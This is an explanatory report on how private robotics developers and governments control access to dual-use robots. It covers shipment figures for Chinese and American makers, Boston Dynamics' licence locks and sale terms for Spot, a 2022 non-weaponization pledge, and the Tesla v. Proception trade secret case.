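# Security and access controls for dual-use advanced robotics held by private developers

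## What counts as dual-use robotics, and who holds it

Dual-use robotics means robots, robot parts, robot software and manufacturing know-how that have both civilian and military uses. Most of the concern is about advanced robots, which sense, move and act with little or no step-by-step human control. These include human-shaped robots (humanoids), four-legged robots (quadrupeds, often called robot dogs) and the mobile robots that carry goods around warehouses. Private companies design, build and sell most of this technology, so they initially decide who gets it. An access control is any rule or technical lock that determines who may obtain, use or change a technology. In robotics, companies set some of these controls and governments set the rest.

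### Two senses of "dual-use"

Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term "dual-use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technology behind weapons of mass destruction also served peaceful purposes. Arms control and export control officials now use the term for anything with both a civilian and a military use. Righetti and Boulanin adopt a broader sense, which covers anything made for a good or harmless purpose that somebody could put to a harmful use its makers did not intend. Only the broader sense depends on harm and on the maker's intent.

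A warehouse robot shows how differently the narrow and broad tests work. It easily passes the narrow test because armies have depots. It barely passes the broad one because, although someone could load it with explosives, they could do the same with a van, which isn't confined to a building.

A quadruped robot with a camera is dual-use because the abilities that let it inspect a factory also let it scout a military position. China's commerce ministry names reconnaissance among the military applications in its new export rules for robots. The robot's maker or owner could also use it to spy on ordinary people, and so could others. The US government warned in July 2026 that hostile actors could take remote control of internet-connected robots or use their data for surveillance.

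A drone flight controller is the small computer, with its software, that keeps a multi-rotor drone stable in the air. Righetti and Boulanin point to Betaflight, a free and open-source flight-control program that Ukrainian drone makers now use to build kamikaze drones. Betaflight therefore meets the narrow test. The broad test is harder to apply because, as Righetti and Boulanin say, military use is not automatically misuse, and few Ukrainians would call this use harmful. The Islamic State's use of commercial drones and open-source drone software meets the broad test more clearly.

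A surgical robot would be useful in a field hospital, so it is dual-use in the narrow sense too. Someone could also use one to hurt a person. Righetti and Boulanin still place it well below the flight controller, which is easier to misuse directly and gives the misuser mobility, allowing harm on a larger scale.

All four products are dual-use on some reading, so the label does little to distinguish them. They differ in how much work it would take to turn them to a harmful use and in how much harm could follow. Righetti and Boulanin want developers to weigh both before publishing their work. Regulators face the same difficulty, so they list measurable properties such as weight, speed, range and the ability to climb.

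### What a developer can protect, and how it gets out

A robotics company has four things worth guarding: the machine, its parts, its software and its know-how.

Once a robot is sold, its maker no longer chooses who owns it, and a rival can buy one and take it apart. Unitree, a manufacturer in Hangzhou, has sold thousands of humanoids to university researchers and other robot makers, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). A maker can keep control of a robot by not selling it. The American quadruped pioneer Boston Dynamics, the Swiss company ANYbotics and other non-Chinese makers mostly offer robots as a service, according to 彭 (2026) in *中国四足机器人，再现无人机的全球统治力*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Under this arrangement, the customer pays for the robot's work and the maker can take the robot back.

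A competent engineer can measure a robot's motors, sensors and reducers (the gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for force) and copy them, though making the copies still takes a factory. A company that buys these parts also shares its requirements with suppliers, who have other customers. Unitree makes its own, which Robotics & Automation News (2026) connects with its effort to build cheaper humanoids. Making them in-house presumably also means that fewer outsiders see the drawings.

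Software is easy to copy, and the owner keeps the original, so the owner may not notice a theft. This matters most for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Companies increasingly train robot foundation models, large AI models that learn from many robots and tasks and that engineers then adapt to a particular machine. Weights that work across many robot bodies need far less engineering to run on a different machine than a control program written for one robot arm. Righetti and Boulanin call such models, when developers publish them openly, increasingly "misuse-ready".

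Know-how is what engineers know that the files do not contain, and departing staff take it with them. It is also the slowest to acquire, so owning a rival's robot does not enable a company to build ten thousand of them. AgiBot, a Shanghai manufacturer, was promoting itself but made a sound point when it told Global Times that a working prototype, a product fit for mass production, a supply chain and a maintenance network are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

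Buying the company is a legal way to get all four at once, and the staff usually stay. Boston Dynamics has changed owners several times.

Companies have three main ways to keep control of their technology. They can keep designs, code and methods secret, and the law protects these as trade secrets if they are valuable and the owner takes reasonable steps to hide them. They can license a robot's software to customers on conditions, then limit the licence, let it lapse or withdraw it. They can also restrict a tool's release by issuing it in stages, in a weakened version or only to users they have checked.

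States have three controls of their own. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, its software or its know-how abroad. A market ban keeps a product out of a country. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission imposed one on new foreign-made humanoid and quadruped robots. Ownership review lets a government examine a foreign buyer's purchase of a company and block it.

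Each of these controls has gaps. Secrecy does little to protect the external design of a machine that anyone can buy, and ownership review does not stop an engineer from resigning and taking technical knowledge elsewhere. Licence terms constrain only people who agreed to them or whose robots still depend on the maker.

### Who ships the robots

Humanoids get most of the attention but make up a small share of robots. Customers installed around 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). The same report gives the first humanoid count by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's statistical body, which found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025. The federation counts only robots for industrial and professional service use, excluding consumer and military machines, and does not require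 a humanoid to have legs.

The commercial research firms count more broadly and get more than twice as many. For 2025, Omdia counted around 15,000 humanoids (Chan, 2026, *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025*), and Counterpoint Research counted about 16,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Robotics and world models are AI's next frontier*). IDC counted about 18,000, up 508 percent in a year, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

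Global humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 alone exceeded those totals. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, a California research firm. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the figure at more than 22,000. Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, published on December 4 in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), bring the total for the first nine months to over 38,000.

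| Period | Counted by | Humanoids worldwide | AgiBot | Unitree | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | about 15,000 | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | Chan |
| 2025 | Counterpoint | about 16,000 | about 5,200 | about 4,200 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2025 | IDC | about 18,000 | about 5,200 | second place; Unitree itself claims over 5,500 | CGTN |
| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | 8,400 (44%) | 5,900 (31%) | WAM |
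| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 (43%) | over 7,000 (31%) | Counterpoint Research |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint | over 16,000 | 28.8% | 26.1% | IT之家 |

A Chinese industry committee gave a figure far above this range, claiming that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Counterpoint attributes about 19,500 machines in that period to the five largest vendors and about 3,000 to everyone else. It seems more likely that the committee uses a looser definition of a humanoid than that the research firms missed some 20,000 robots.

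Estimates of Chinese makers' share of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 run from 80 to 90 percent, and much of the spread comes from different figures for the world total. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Chinese makers shipped 14,400 humanoids that year, which is 80 percent of IDC's world total and 90 percent of Counterpoint's. Smart Analytics Global put the share above 97 percent for the first half of 2026, and The Straits Times gives 97 percent for the first three quarters without naming the firm that counted.

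American output of humanoid robots is small by every estimate, though the exact number is unclear. Omdia puts Tesla and Figure AI, two of the best-known US developers, at no more than a few hundred humanoids each in 2025. Counterpoint ranks Tesla fifth in the world with a share of just under 5 percent, which would be nearly 800 machines. Smart Analytics Global estimates that all non-Chinese makers together shipped fewer than 600 in the first half of 2026.

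Most Chinese humanoids are sold in China. Chinese customers made up more than 85 percent of world demand in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global figures reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). The Chinese industry site CNMRA estimates that about 30 percent of Chinese humanoids went abroad in 2025, and that 30 percent of those went to North America. North America therefore received roughly 9 percent of Chinese humanoids, or about 1,300 machines based on Xinhua's total, which is probably more than American makers shipped.

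Quadrupeds are the older and larger market. Counterpoint counted 46,000 worldwide in 2025, more than 90 percent of them from Chinese firms, and 35,000 in the first half of 2026, 37 percent of them from Unitree, 彭 reports. IDC counted over 49,000 for the same half-year, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球四足機器人上半年出貨增92.5% 行業應用成成長引擎* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance estimates 82,000 for 2025, about 80 percent of them Chinese, in figures on CNMRA. The exact totals are unreliable, but the same countries and companies lead in all of them.

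### One country's lead, many firms

Counterpoint and IDC both rank AgiBot first among humanoid robot makers for 2025, and it also leads the 2026 counts, but its position is too unstable for it to dictate terms to others. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot's share of the humanoid market fell from 43 percent in the first half of 2026 to under 29 percent in the third quarter, while the share of UBTech, a Shenzhen company, rose from 4.4 percent to 19.8 percent. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, Liu reports for CNN in *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*, and they draw on a deep local supply chain of motors, reducers and sensors.

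Five vendors still account for about 85 percent of humanoid shipments, but no single company can withhold most of the world's humanoids, because a foreign buyer whom Unitree turns away can go to AgiBot. The Chinese government does have that power, and on November 30, 2026, it announced export licences for some of the most advanced humanoids. A buyer it turns away has only a few hundred American and European machines to choose from.

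### Why shipments do not measure ability

These shipment figures reveal little about what the robots can do, partly because of who buys them. Counterpoint found that over 60 percent of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance or to research and data production, while 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing and logistics. Smart Analytics Global classed more than 70 percent of shipments in the same period as industrial or commercial. The difference is probably a matter of labels, since a humanoid that dances at a shop opening could count as either entertainment or commercial use. Susanne Bieller, the secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters that many of the 2025 humanoids were not doing productive work, and that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers"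 in their plants.

Counting shipments also gives very different machines equal weight. Unitree's quadrupeds for schools and shows now cost a few tens of thousands of yuan, 彭 reports, and robots of that kind usually carry less than 5 kilograms. A quadruped for aluminium smelters, from a Chinese specialist firm, carries up to 200 kilograms and sells for around 300,000 yuan. If a company keeps its best robots for its own laboratories or factories, shipment counts leave them out.

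There is little direct evidence of how developers' abilities compare. Wu Xiang, a vice-president at the Chinese robot maker Pudu, told 彭 that Chinese, American and European teams are converging on perception and motion control and that the gap is smaller than outsiders think. Wu has a commercial interest, but he was not claiming a Chinese lead. A July 2026 ranking by the legal research company LexisNexis, which Liu cites, put Chinese firms in the top five places for patent strength and six of the top ten. The ranking covered only startups, which excludes Tesla, and a strong patent portfolio does not show that a firm can build a robot capable of tasks such as folding laundry.

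China's clearest gap is in AI chips and software. Its humanoid makers depend on the American company Nvidia for both, even as they switch to Chinese suppliers for the rest of the hardware, according to *Embodied AI*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China. In November 2026 the US government restricted Chinese firms' remote access to Nvidia's most advanced chips.

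## Boston Dynamics: sale terms and software licences

Spot, the quadruped robot that Boston Dynamics builds in Massachusetts, can walk only with the company's continuing permission. Boston Dynamics publishes its contracts, a security paper and some of its developer code, so outsiders can see how that permission works and what its limits are. Hyundai Motor Group owns 80 percent of the company and the Japanese investor SoftBank owns the rest, though Boston Dynamics describes itself as an independent business within Hyundai.

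### How the lock works

Boston Dynamics' controls on Spot begin when a customer orders one. When open sales started in June 2020, the robot cost $74,500, only US customers could buy it, and most could buy no more than two, The Robot Report wrote at the time. Michael Perry, then the company's vice-president for business development, said it could do little in advance beyond confirming that the purchase was valid and that the buyer was not on a US Commerce Department watch list, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The company did turn away a customer who wanted Spot for a haunted house. Perry told the Associated Press, in an interview that NDTV carried, that this "frames the robot in a negative context".

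Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), the buyer owns the robot on delivery but only licenses its software. The licence is limited and non-transferable, and it lasts for a term stated in the order. The company therefore keeps some control over the robot after selling it.

The licence is a record stored on the robot. It contains that robot's serial number, a start date, an end date and the features it unlocks, according to a Boston Dynamics developer file (2022). A licence copied from another Spot won't work, because the serial numbers differ. Some features, such as commanding each joint directly, need a separate licence (Boston Dynamics, *Joint Control*).

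The licence check can stop an operator from powering the motors, which a legged robot needs to stand up. Boston Dynamics' *Source code for bosdyn.client.power* (2023) lists a licence failure among the errors that can block the power command, alongside a missing battery and an engaged emergency stop.

From software version 3.1, customers can let Spot fetch licence updates automatically from a Boston Dynamics server. Customers who keep the robot off the internet can still load a new licence by hand, according to release notes reproduced by the Australian reseller Sphere Drones.

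Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) explains why an owner would find it hard to delete the check. From the moment the robot starts, each layer of software verifies a cryptographic signature on the next, and only Boston Dynamics holds the signing keys. If anyone alters the main software, the signature no longer matches and the robot stops operating. The company wrote the paper to reassure customers that thieves and hackers could not tamper with their robots, but the same design also prevents customers from altering the software.

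The lock has some gaps:

- Spot can work with no outside network at all. The company can log in remotely to service a robot, but it does so only with the customer's consent, and the customer can block the connection. A robot kept offline therefore probably goes on working until the end date of the licence already on it.
- Boston Dynamics designed its physical protections against brief access. It concedes that someone with unlimited time and a stolen robot might find new ways to get at the data on board.
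- The signatures cover the robot's own software and not whatever a customer bolts to its back. An authorised user can approve an attached device to send the robot commands, and a device with its own trigger and radio needs no approval from the robot at all.

The last gap matters most for weapons, because arming a Spot does not require breaking the lock.

### What the buyer agrees to

Boston Dynamics revised its sale terms on December 11, 2025. Buyers may not intentionally use Spot to hurt or intimidate people or animals. They also may not use it as a weapon, "to enable any weapon", or for illegal or "ultra-hazardous" purposes. Any of these uses voids the warranty and ends the software licence automatically and immediately, and the company may then disable some or all of the robot's functions.

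The wording is broader than a ban on guns, since "enable any weapon" could cover a robot that carries ammunition. It is also vaguer, because the company does not define a weapon or intimidation. A suspect who sees a robot dog come through the door may well find it intimidating. The buyer's promise to avoid prohibited uses ends with "and if you do, it is at your own risk", which reads more like a disclaimer of liability than a prohibition.

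The buyer also agrees to follow the company's published ethical principles. Boston Dynamics says in them that it will not work with anyone who wants to use its robots as weapons or "autonomous targeting systems", or in ways that violate privacy and civil rights laws.

Boston Dynamics restricts resale only for universities and other academic buyers who took a discount. To sell to a non-academic institution, they must repay the discount or wait two years. Other buyers may sell the robot but not transfer its software licence, so a second-hand buyer presumably has to go back to Boston Dynamics to get a working robot. This is a stronger control than a ban on resale, which the company would have trouble enforcing.

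Buyers also agree by contract not to reverse-engineer or copy Spot. Secrecy only weakly protects a machine on open sale, and the contract adds some protection because it also binds rivals who buy one. The company mostly refers buyers to existing law on exports. They must follow US export rules and must not help anyone develop missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Disputes go to the courts of Suffolk County, Massachusetts, without a jury. The contract bars each side from claiming indirect losses from the other, except in cases of prohibited use or reverse engineering. A customer who arms a Spot could therefore face a claim larger than the robot's price.

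A lease gives Boston Dynamics much more power than a sale does. The table compares the sale terms with the company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), which have the same date.

| | Sale | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the robot | Customer | Boston Dynamics |
| Passing it on | Allowed, with limits for academic buyers; the software licence stays behind | Only with written consent |
| Inspection | No right to inspect | On ten days' written notice |
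| What triggers action | Actual misuse | Misuse, or "credible information" that the customer intends it |
| Strongest remedy | End the licence and disable functions | Take the robot back, with or without legal process |

A leasing company can act on credible information about planned misuse, while a seller has to wait for the misuse to happen. This difference helps explain why the service model common among non-Chinese quadruped makers is a security control as well as a source of steady income.

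### What changed after 2020

The ban on weapons dates from the first open sales in 2020, when online buyers had to agree not to arm their robots, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale For $75,000* (2020). The warning about homes has loosened a little. In 2020 the company told buyers that Spot was "not certified safe for in-home use"; it now says the robot is not intended for use in homes or near children, except as its documentation provides. The current terms also have clauses for buyers in the European Union and Britain, where the company did not sell Spot at first.

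Boston Dynamics now requires US police forces and other public safety agencies to adopt and publish a policy for using its robots before the first one arrives. The policy should cover privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponization. Agencies must also enrol in safety training and review with the company how they will explain the robot to the public. Boston Dynamics does not claim a right to approve the policy, so the policy mainly gives local residents and councillors a standard to hold the agency to.

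The December 2025 revision kept the weapons ban, but the robot's everyday work has moved closer to guarding. In January 2026 the company added security patrols as a type of mission that customers can set up, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 with new Spot Cam* (2026). A patrolling robot can unsettle people without carrying anything, so the clause on intimidation may come to matter more than the one on weapons.

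### The enforcement ladder

In 2020, Perry described three penalties for breaking the terms. The company could void the warranty, decline to repair the robot and not renew its licence, which would eventually cause the robot to deactivate.

Voiding the warranty deters misuse only by customers who value the warranty, and someone who buys a Spot for a single stunt loses almost nothing when it is voided. The warranty lasts twelve months, or ninety days for parts that wear out, unless the customer has bought a service plan.

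Refusing repairs affects a customer only once the robot breaks. The threat is serious for a power company that wants its robot to inspect the same substation every night for years, and the ban on opening the robot strengthens it by making the customer depend on Boston Dynamics' technicians. The threat is weaker for a government with engineers and spare robots.

Letting the licence lapse is the only penalty that stops a working robot, and it works only if the licence has an end date and the lock holds until then. The 2025 terms go further by ending the licence at the moment of misuse. But legal termination does not switch off a robot that has no connection to the company, and an owner who has just armed a robot is unlikely to let a technician connect to it.

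Boston Dynamics also has to find out about misuse, and it depends heavily on its customers for this. According to its *Spot Privacy Notice*, Spot sends the company performance data whenever the robot is online, unless the customer turns this off. The company receives more detailed service logs only if the customer authorises it or sends them. Such data may show how far a robot walked or how often it fell, but probably would not show what someone had attached to it. An owner who wants to hide misuse can turn off data sharing, block remote service and load licences by hand. In practice, the company is likely to learn of misuse from news reports.

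### A paintball gun in an art gallery

The best-known test of Boston Dynamics' sale terms, made public through the news, came in February 2021, when the Brooklyn art group MSCHF bought a Spot, mounted a paintball gun on its back and put it in a mock gallery. Members of the public could take turns steering the robot and firing the gun from a web browser. MSCHF called the project *Spot's Rampage* and announced it several days ahead.

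In a public statement before the event, Boston Dynamics condemned any portrayal of its technology that promoted violence, harm or intimidation. It warned that breaking the terms of sale would void the warranty and cut off updates, service and repair. MSCHF told visitors that if the robot stopped working, they should suspect a hidden override. It also said Boston Dynamics had privately offered it two more robots for free if it removed the gun, but the event went ahead.

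MSCHF did not clearly break the rule. Nobody was in the gallery to be harmed or intimidated, and the targets were paint-spattered props. Boston Dynamics' best argument was that a paintball gun is a weapon, or close enough to one, but a court might have wanted a definition. Even if the gun counted as a weapon, voiding the warranty did not matter to people who needed the robot for one afternoon, and refusing repairs mattered little more. The company could have stopped the show only if it had been able to withdraw the licence within days.

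The company also had nearly ideal conditions for enforcement, because it knew who the buyer was, what the buyer planned to do and on which day. A private owner with worse intentions would have kept such plans secret.

The terms still had some effect in this episode, though they protected the company's reputation more than they controlled the robot. They let the company disown the project at once and point to a rule it had already set, which was useful to a firm whose stated aim in 2020 was, in Perry's words, "to make sure people trust robots".

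### Police and soldiers

Boston Dynamics' rules allow sales to police. The company says it is committed to working with police departments and military agencies, and lists tasks such as inspecting suspicious packages and unexploded bombs. The Massachusetts State Police leased a Spot for its bomb squad for three months in 2019. Perry defended the deal in Inverse's *Boston Dynamics says robot dogs aren't meant to harm*, saying the robot was there to scout dangerous places and not to harm anyone. By late 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot, according to the company's count in Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025).

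New York's use of Spot raised objections that Boston Dynamics' terms do not cover. The city's police leased one of the robots in 2020 and, in 2021, sent it to a home invasion in the Bronx and to a public housing building in Manhattan. It carried no weapon, and the company had no reason to withdraw its licence. Residents and politicians objected, mainly to the surveillance of poor neighbourhoods and the cost, and the police ended the lease early. Two years later a new mayor brought the robots back. Elected officials made both decisions, and the contract played little part in them.

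The wording is harder to apply to military use. In 2021, cadets at the French military academy of Saint-Cyr used a Spot in combat exercises. Shark Robotics, a French distributor, had supplied the robot, and Boston Dynamics said it had not known about the exercises in advance. Perry nonetheless said that keeping people out of danger was a valid reason for armies to use robots.

Whether such an exercise breaks the rules depends on what "enable any weapon" means. A strict reading would forbid using a robot to look round a corner so that a soldier can shoot whoever is there, because the robot has helped someone use a weapon. However, the company's principles mention only weapons and autonomous targeting, and its willingness to sell to armies suggests that it reads the clause as a ban only on robots that carry or aim weapons. It could probably hold its military customers only to this narrow reading,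 since it rarely sees what they do. The narrow reading also leaves reconnaissance, perhaps the most useful military job for a small quadruped, largely unrestricted.

### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics tried to extend its rule to other companies by publishing an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, with five other robotics organisations: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese maker Unitree.

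The signatories pledged not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. They promised to review their customers' intended applications "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

The signatories then added an exception, saying they were not taking issue with "existing technologies that nations and their government agencies use to defend themselves" and to uphold their laws. This was probably meant to reassure governments that the letter was not an attack on armed drones or bomb-disposal robots, but it also makes the pledge harder to apply. A signatory could argue that a robot designed for an army from the start is not general-purpose. A quadruped with a rifle is also arguably an existing technology by now.

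The letter set up no enforcement body and no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Nobody audits the signatories, hears complaints or can expel a member. The promise to review customers depends on how well each company's own sales department does it. Boston Dynamics acknowledged at the time that its commitment alone was "not enough to fully address all the potential risks", and said it would work with policymakers to prohibit misuse.

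Journalists can still quote a public pledge back at a signatory, and employees can cite it when they object to a contract. Both depend on someone finding the breach, which is harder when the robots are sold through distributors.

### The company that sells to armies

Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia firm in which a South Korean defence company has since bought a majority stake, did not sign. It makes a quadruped called the Vision 60 and sells mainly to military customers. At a US Army trade show in October 2021, the gun maker SWORD International displayed a Vision 60 with a remotely operated rifle on its back.

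Jiren Parikh, then Ghost's chief executive, said in an interview that month that Ghost did not make the weapons and would not dictate to government customers how they used the robots. The company did restrict who could buy them. It sold to the US and allied governments, and refused to ship to Russia or China, even to commercial customers.

Boston Dynamics sells to many kinds of buyer but restricts how they use its robots, while Ghost restricts who can buy its robots and leaves decisions about their use to the customer. Ghost's rule is much easier to enforce, because a company knows where it ships its robots but rarely knows what people do with them. It also matches how governments usually control arms. However, if an allied army uses an armed Vision 60 badly, Ghost has no rule against it and presumably would not want one.

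### Does a refusal stop anyone?

Boston Dynamics' terms have probably not reduced the number of armed robot dogs in the world by much, because buyers it refuses can usually go elsewhere. An army that wants an armed quadruped can buy one from Ghost and have its own engineers do any remaining work. Private buyers can't easily buy from Ghost, but they can generally buy a Chinese robot instead. Chinese firms supply most of the world's quadrupeds, and the cheapest cost a small fraction of what Spot did at launch. Some of these firms signed no pledge, and Unitree, which did, can choose how far to honour it.

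There are three replies to the objection that a refused buyer can go to a rival. The first is that the rival's robot may be worse at the job, which was a better argument in 2020, when Spot had few commercial competitors, than it is now. The second is that a company is entitled to decide what its own products do, whether or not refusing a sale changes the outcome. That seems right, but it is an argument about responsibility, not security. The third and most practical reply is that refusals and conditions work on customers who need the company afterwards, such as police forces, factories and utilities, which have most of the legitimate reasons to own a Spot. Most of these customers would have behaved anyway, but the terms give their lawyers and managers a reason to say no when somebody suggests mounting something on the robot.

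The terms also follow the company's commercial interest quite closely. In 2020 Boston Dynamics turned down a haunted house but was willing to supply bomb squads. A haunted house poses little threat to public safety, but it makes for bad publicity. Controls that a company writes for itself tend to block the uses that would embarrass it, which are only partly the same as the dangerous ones.

Boston Dynamics can change its terms for new buyers without any outside body's approval, and it has revised them repeatedly. Existing contracts can change only with both sides' consent. Hyundai, as majority owner, could presumably press the company to revise its terms. A customer who thinks the company has wrongly withdrawn a licence can sue, but only after the robot has stopped working.

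In 2023 Boston Dynamics backed a Massachusetts bill to make it illegal for most people to mount a weapon on a robot, with exceptions for the military and some police work. Such a law would apply only in Massachusetts, but it would cover robots that the company's contract does not, such as a second-hand Spot, a Chinese quadruped or a home-built machine.

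## Tesla and Figure: trade secrets and founder control

Boston Dynamics' customer contracts do not cover its own engineers, who are better placed than anyone to take its technology elsewhere. To prevent staff from doing so, a robot maker relies mainly on trade secret law. Tesla sued under that law in 2025 to protect the hands of Optimus, its humanoid robot, but a judge refused to stop a former engineer's start-up from shipping its own robotic hands.

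Secrecy also keeps outsiders from seeing what a company's managers do, and whoever runs a robot maker decides what its robots may do. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said publicly how much control of the company he wants before it builds robots in large numbers. At Figure AI, a Californian humanoid maker, a former head of product safety says the company fired him for warning that its robots could seriously injure people.

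### What the owner of a secret has to prove

A company whose trade secrets leak can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and similar state laws. Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a trade secret as nearly any technical or business information, including designs, prototypes, methods and code, that the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep secret. The information must also be valuable because competitors do not know it and could not readily work it out by proper means. A record of which materials tore in tests of a robot hand could qualify, but the number of joints would not, because any buyer can see it.

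The owner must then show that someone misappropriated the secret, either by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came through improper means, or by disclosing or using it in breach of a duty to protect it. Improper means include theft, bribery and breaking a promise of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent development.

Former employees are harder to deal with, because an engineer's memory holds both the employer's secrets and the engineer's own skill. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, treats memorised facts as possible trade secrets but excludes personal skills and talents. An engineer who has spent two years on touch sensors may use what she learned about designing them, but not her employer's test results. The two are hard to separate in one person's memory,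 so these lawsuits tend to depend on evidence about files, which leave a log when someone opens them.

"Reasonable measures" need not be perfect ones. Tesla's list, from its complaint in the Optimus case, gives a good idea of what a large company offers a court:

- All staff sign a nondisclosure agreement that covers everything they learn through the job.
- Guards, cameras and badges control the buildings, and employees escort visitors.
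- Logging in takes a password and a second device, and Tesla limits sensitive files to people with a demonstrated need.
- The security team sends regular reminders, including one that the engineer opened on his last day.

An owner can also lose trade secret protection by disclosing the secret. In a 2026 dispute over self-driving trucks, a Texas appeals court refused to protect the sensor layout of CreateAI, formerly TuSimple, because the company had shown investors the type and position of each sensor, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Court of Appeals Affirms Business Court's Denial of Trade Secret Injunction*.

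A company that wins can obtain an injunction, an order that forbids the other side to use or disclose the secret. It can also win damages, plus up to twice that amount if the taking was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can send federal officers to seize the material without warning the person who holds it. Under the U.S. Code, an injunction may not prevent someone from taking a job, so a robotics company can't use one to stop an employee from joining a competitor. Any conditions an injunction places on the new job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

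### Optimus's hands

Zhongjie "Jay" Li worked at Tesla from August 2022 to September 13, 2024, at first on sensors for Optimus, including those for its hands. Tesla (2025) says in a complaint filed on June 11 in federal court in northern California that it moved him to the robot's chest computer on July 1, 2024, and that he had no business reason to open files about hands after that.

Li allegedly opened many Tesla files. Tesla says he used a web browser on an iPhone on July 13 to download two documents with sensor diagrams and specifications. On August 22, he allegedly used an Android phone to view a 353-slide presentation on touch sensing, and downloaded models of the hand and forearm actuators, the motors that move the joints. He allegedly downloaded the first two documents again on his last day. Tesla also lists searches he made from his work computer, such as "does YC fund companies",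 which refers to the start-up investor Y Combinator.

Six days after Li left Tesla, he and a co-founder incorporated Proception, which announced in March 2025 that it had "successfully built" humanoid hands. Tesla called this pace implausible and pointed to similarities in how the two companies' hands moved. It sought damages, an injunction, and the return and destruction of its files, according to The Fashion Law's *Tesla Sues Former Employee, Startup for "Stealing" AI Trade Secrets* (2025).

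The complaint is one side's account, and parts of it are weaker than they first look. Most of the incidents it lists involve opening a file, not downloading one. Tesla contrasts Proception's few months with its own four years, hundreds of employees and billions of dollars, but the billions paid for the whole Optimus programme, and the complaint elsewhere puts spending on the hand in the millions. Tesla's head of robotics publicly announced in November 2024 that the new hand had 22 degrees of freedom (independent movements), although Fortune (2025) called the programme "highly secretive". Proception's hand also has 22, but this proves little because Tesla had published the number and both teams were imitating the human hand.

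The complaint also shows a gap in Tesla's security. Company policy forbade staff to open internal files in a phone's browser, but by Tesla's own account its system let Li do it. He could still open files on robot hands ten weeks after the company had moved him off that work, and he was doing so at 8:55 pm on his last day, almost seven hours after he stopped using his work laptop. The system did keep a detailed record of what he opened, which helps Tesla in court.

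### The case ends without a verdict

Tesla asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained Proception before any trial, and for fast access to the defendants' evidence. Li and Proception objected that even on a fast schedule, the evidence would arrive too late to help the judge decide. The judge agreed and paused the injunction request until she had dealt with the evidence question, according to the Northern District of California's June 26 order in *Tesla, Inc. v. Proception, Inc* (2025).

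In November, the court denied Tesla an injunction. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Denied Injunction in Robotics Startup Trade Secrets Suit* (2025) reported that the court accepted that Tesla had identified its secrets well enough and would probably suffer irreparable harm, but found that it had not shown it was likely to win on misappropriation. The two sides then settled, and Tesla dismissed the case in June 2026, so no court decided whether Li had taken anything. By then Proception had raised $11 million and was shipping its first hands to researchers and robotics companies, according to The Next Web's *A former Tesla Optimus engineer settled a trade secret lawsuit* (2026). Li called the lawsuit "a resilience test, or pressure test", and Tesla did not comment.

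Other companies have done better with stronger evidence. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, persuaded a judge that its former engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken files. The judge granted a limited injunction that barred Levandowski from Uber's self-driving project, according to Orrick's *ROADBLOCK IN PLACE* (2017). Uber later settled for $245 million. In 2019 the federal district court that heard Tesla's case barred competitors of WeRide, another self-driving company, from using or disclosing source code and schematics allegedly taken from it, according to Jones Day's *Court Grants Rare Preliminary Injunction to Autonomous Vehicle Company WeRide* (2019).

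A rival's rapid progress does not by itself persuade courts that it stole trade secrets. CreateAI's former chief executive founded a competitor that completed a fully driverless trip within about 15 months, but the Texas court still wanted proof that he had taken specific secrets. Musk's AI company, xAI, lost its case against OpenAI for a related reason. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reported that a judge permanently dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not adequately connected OpenAI to the alleged theft by former xAI employees.

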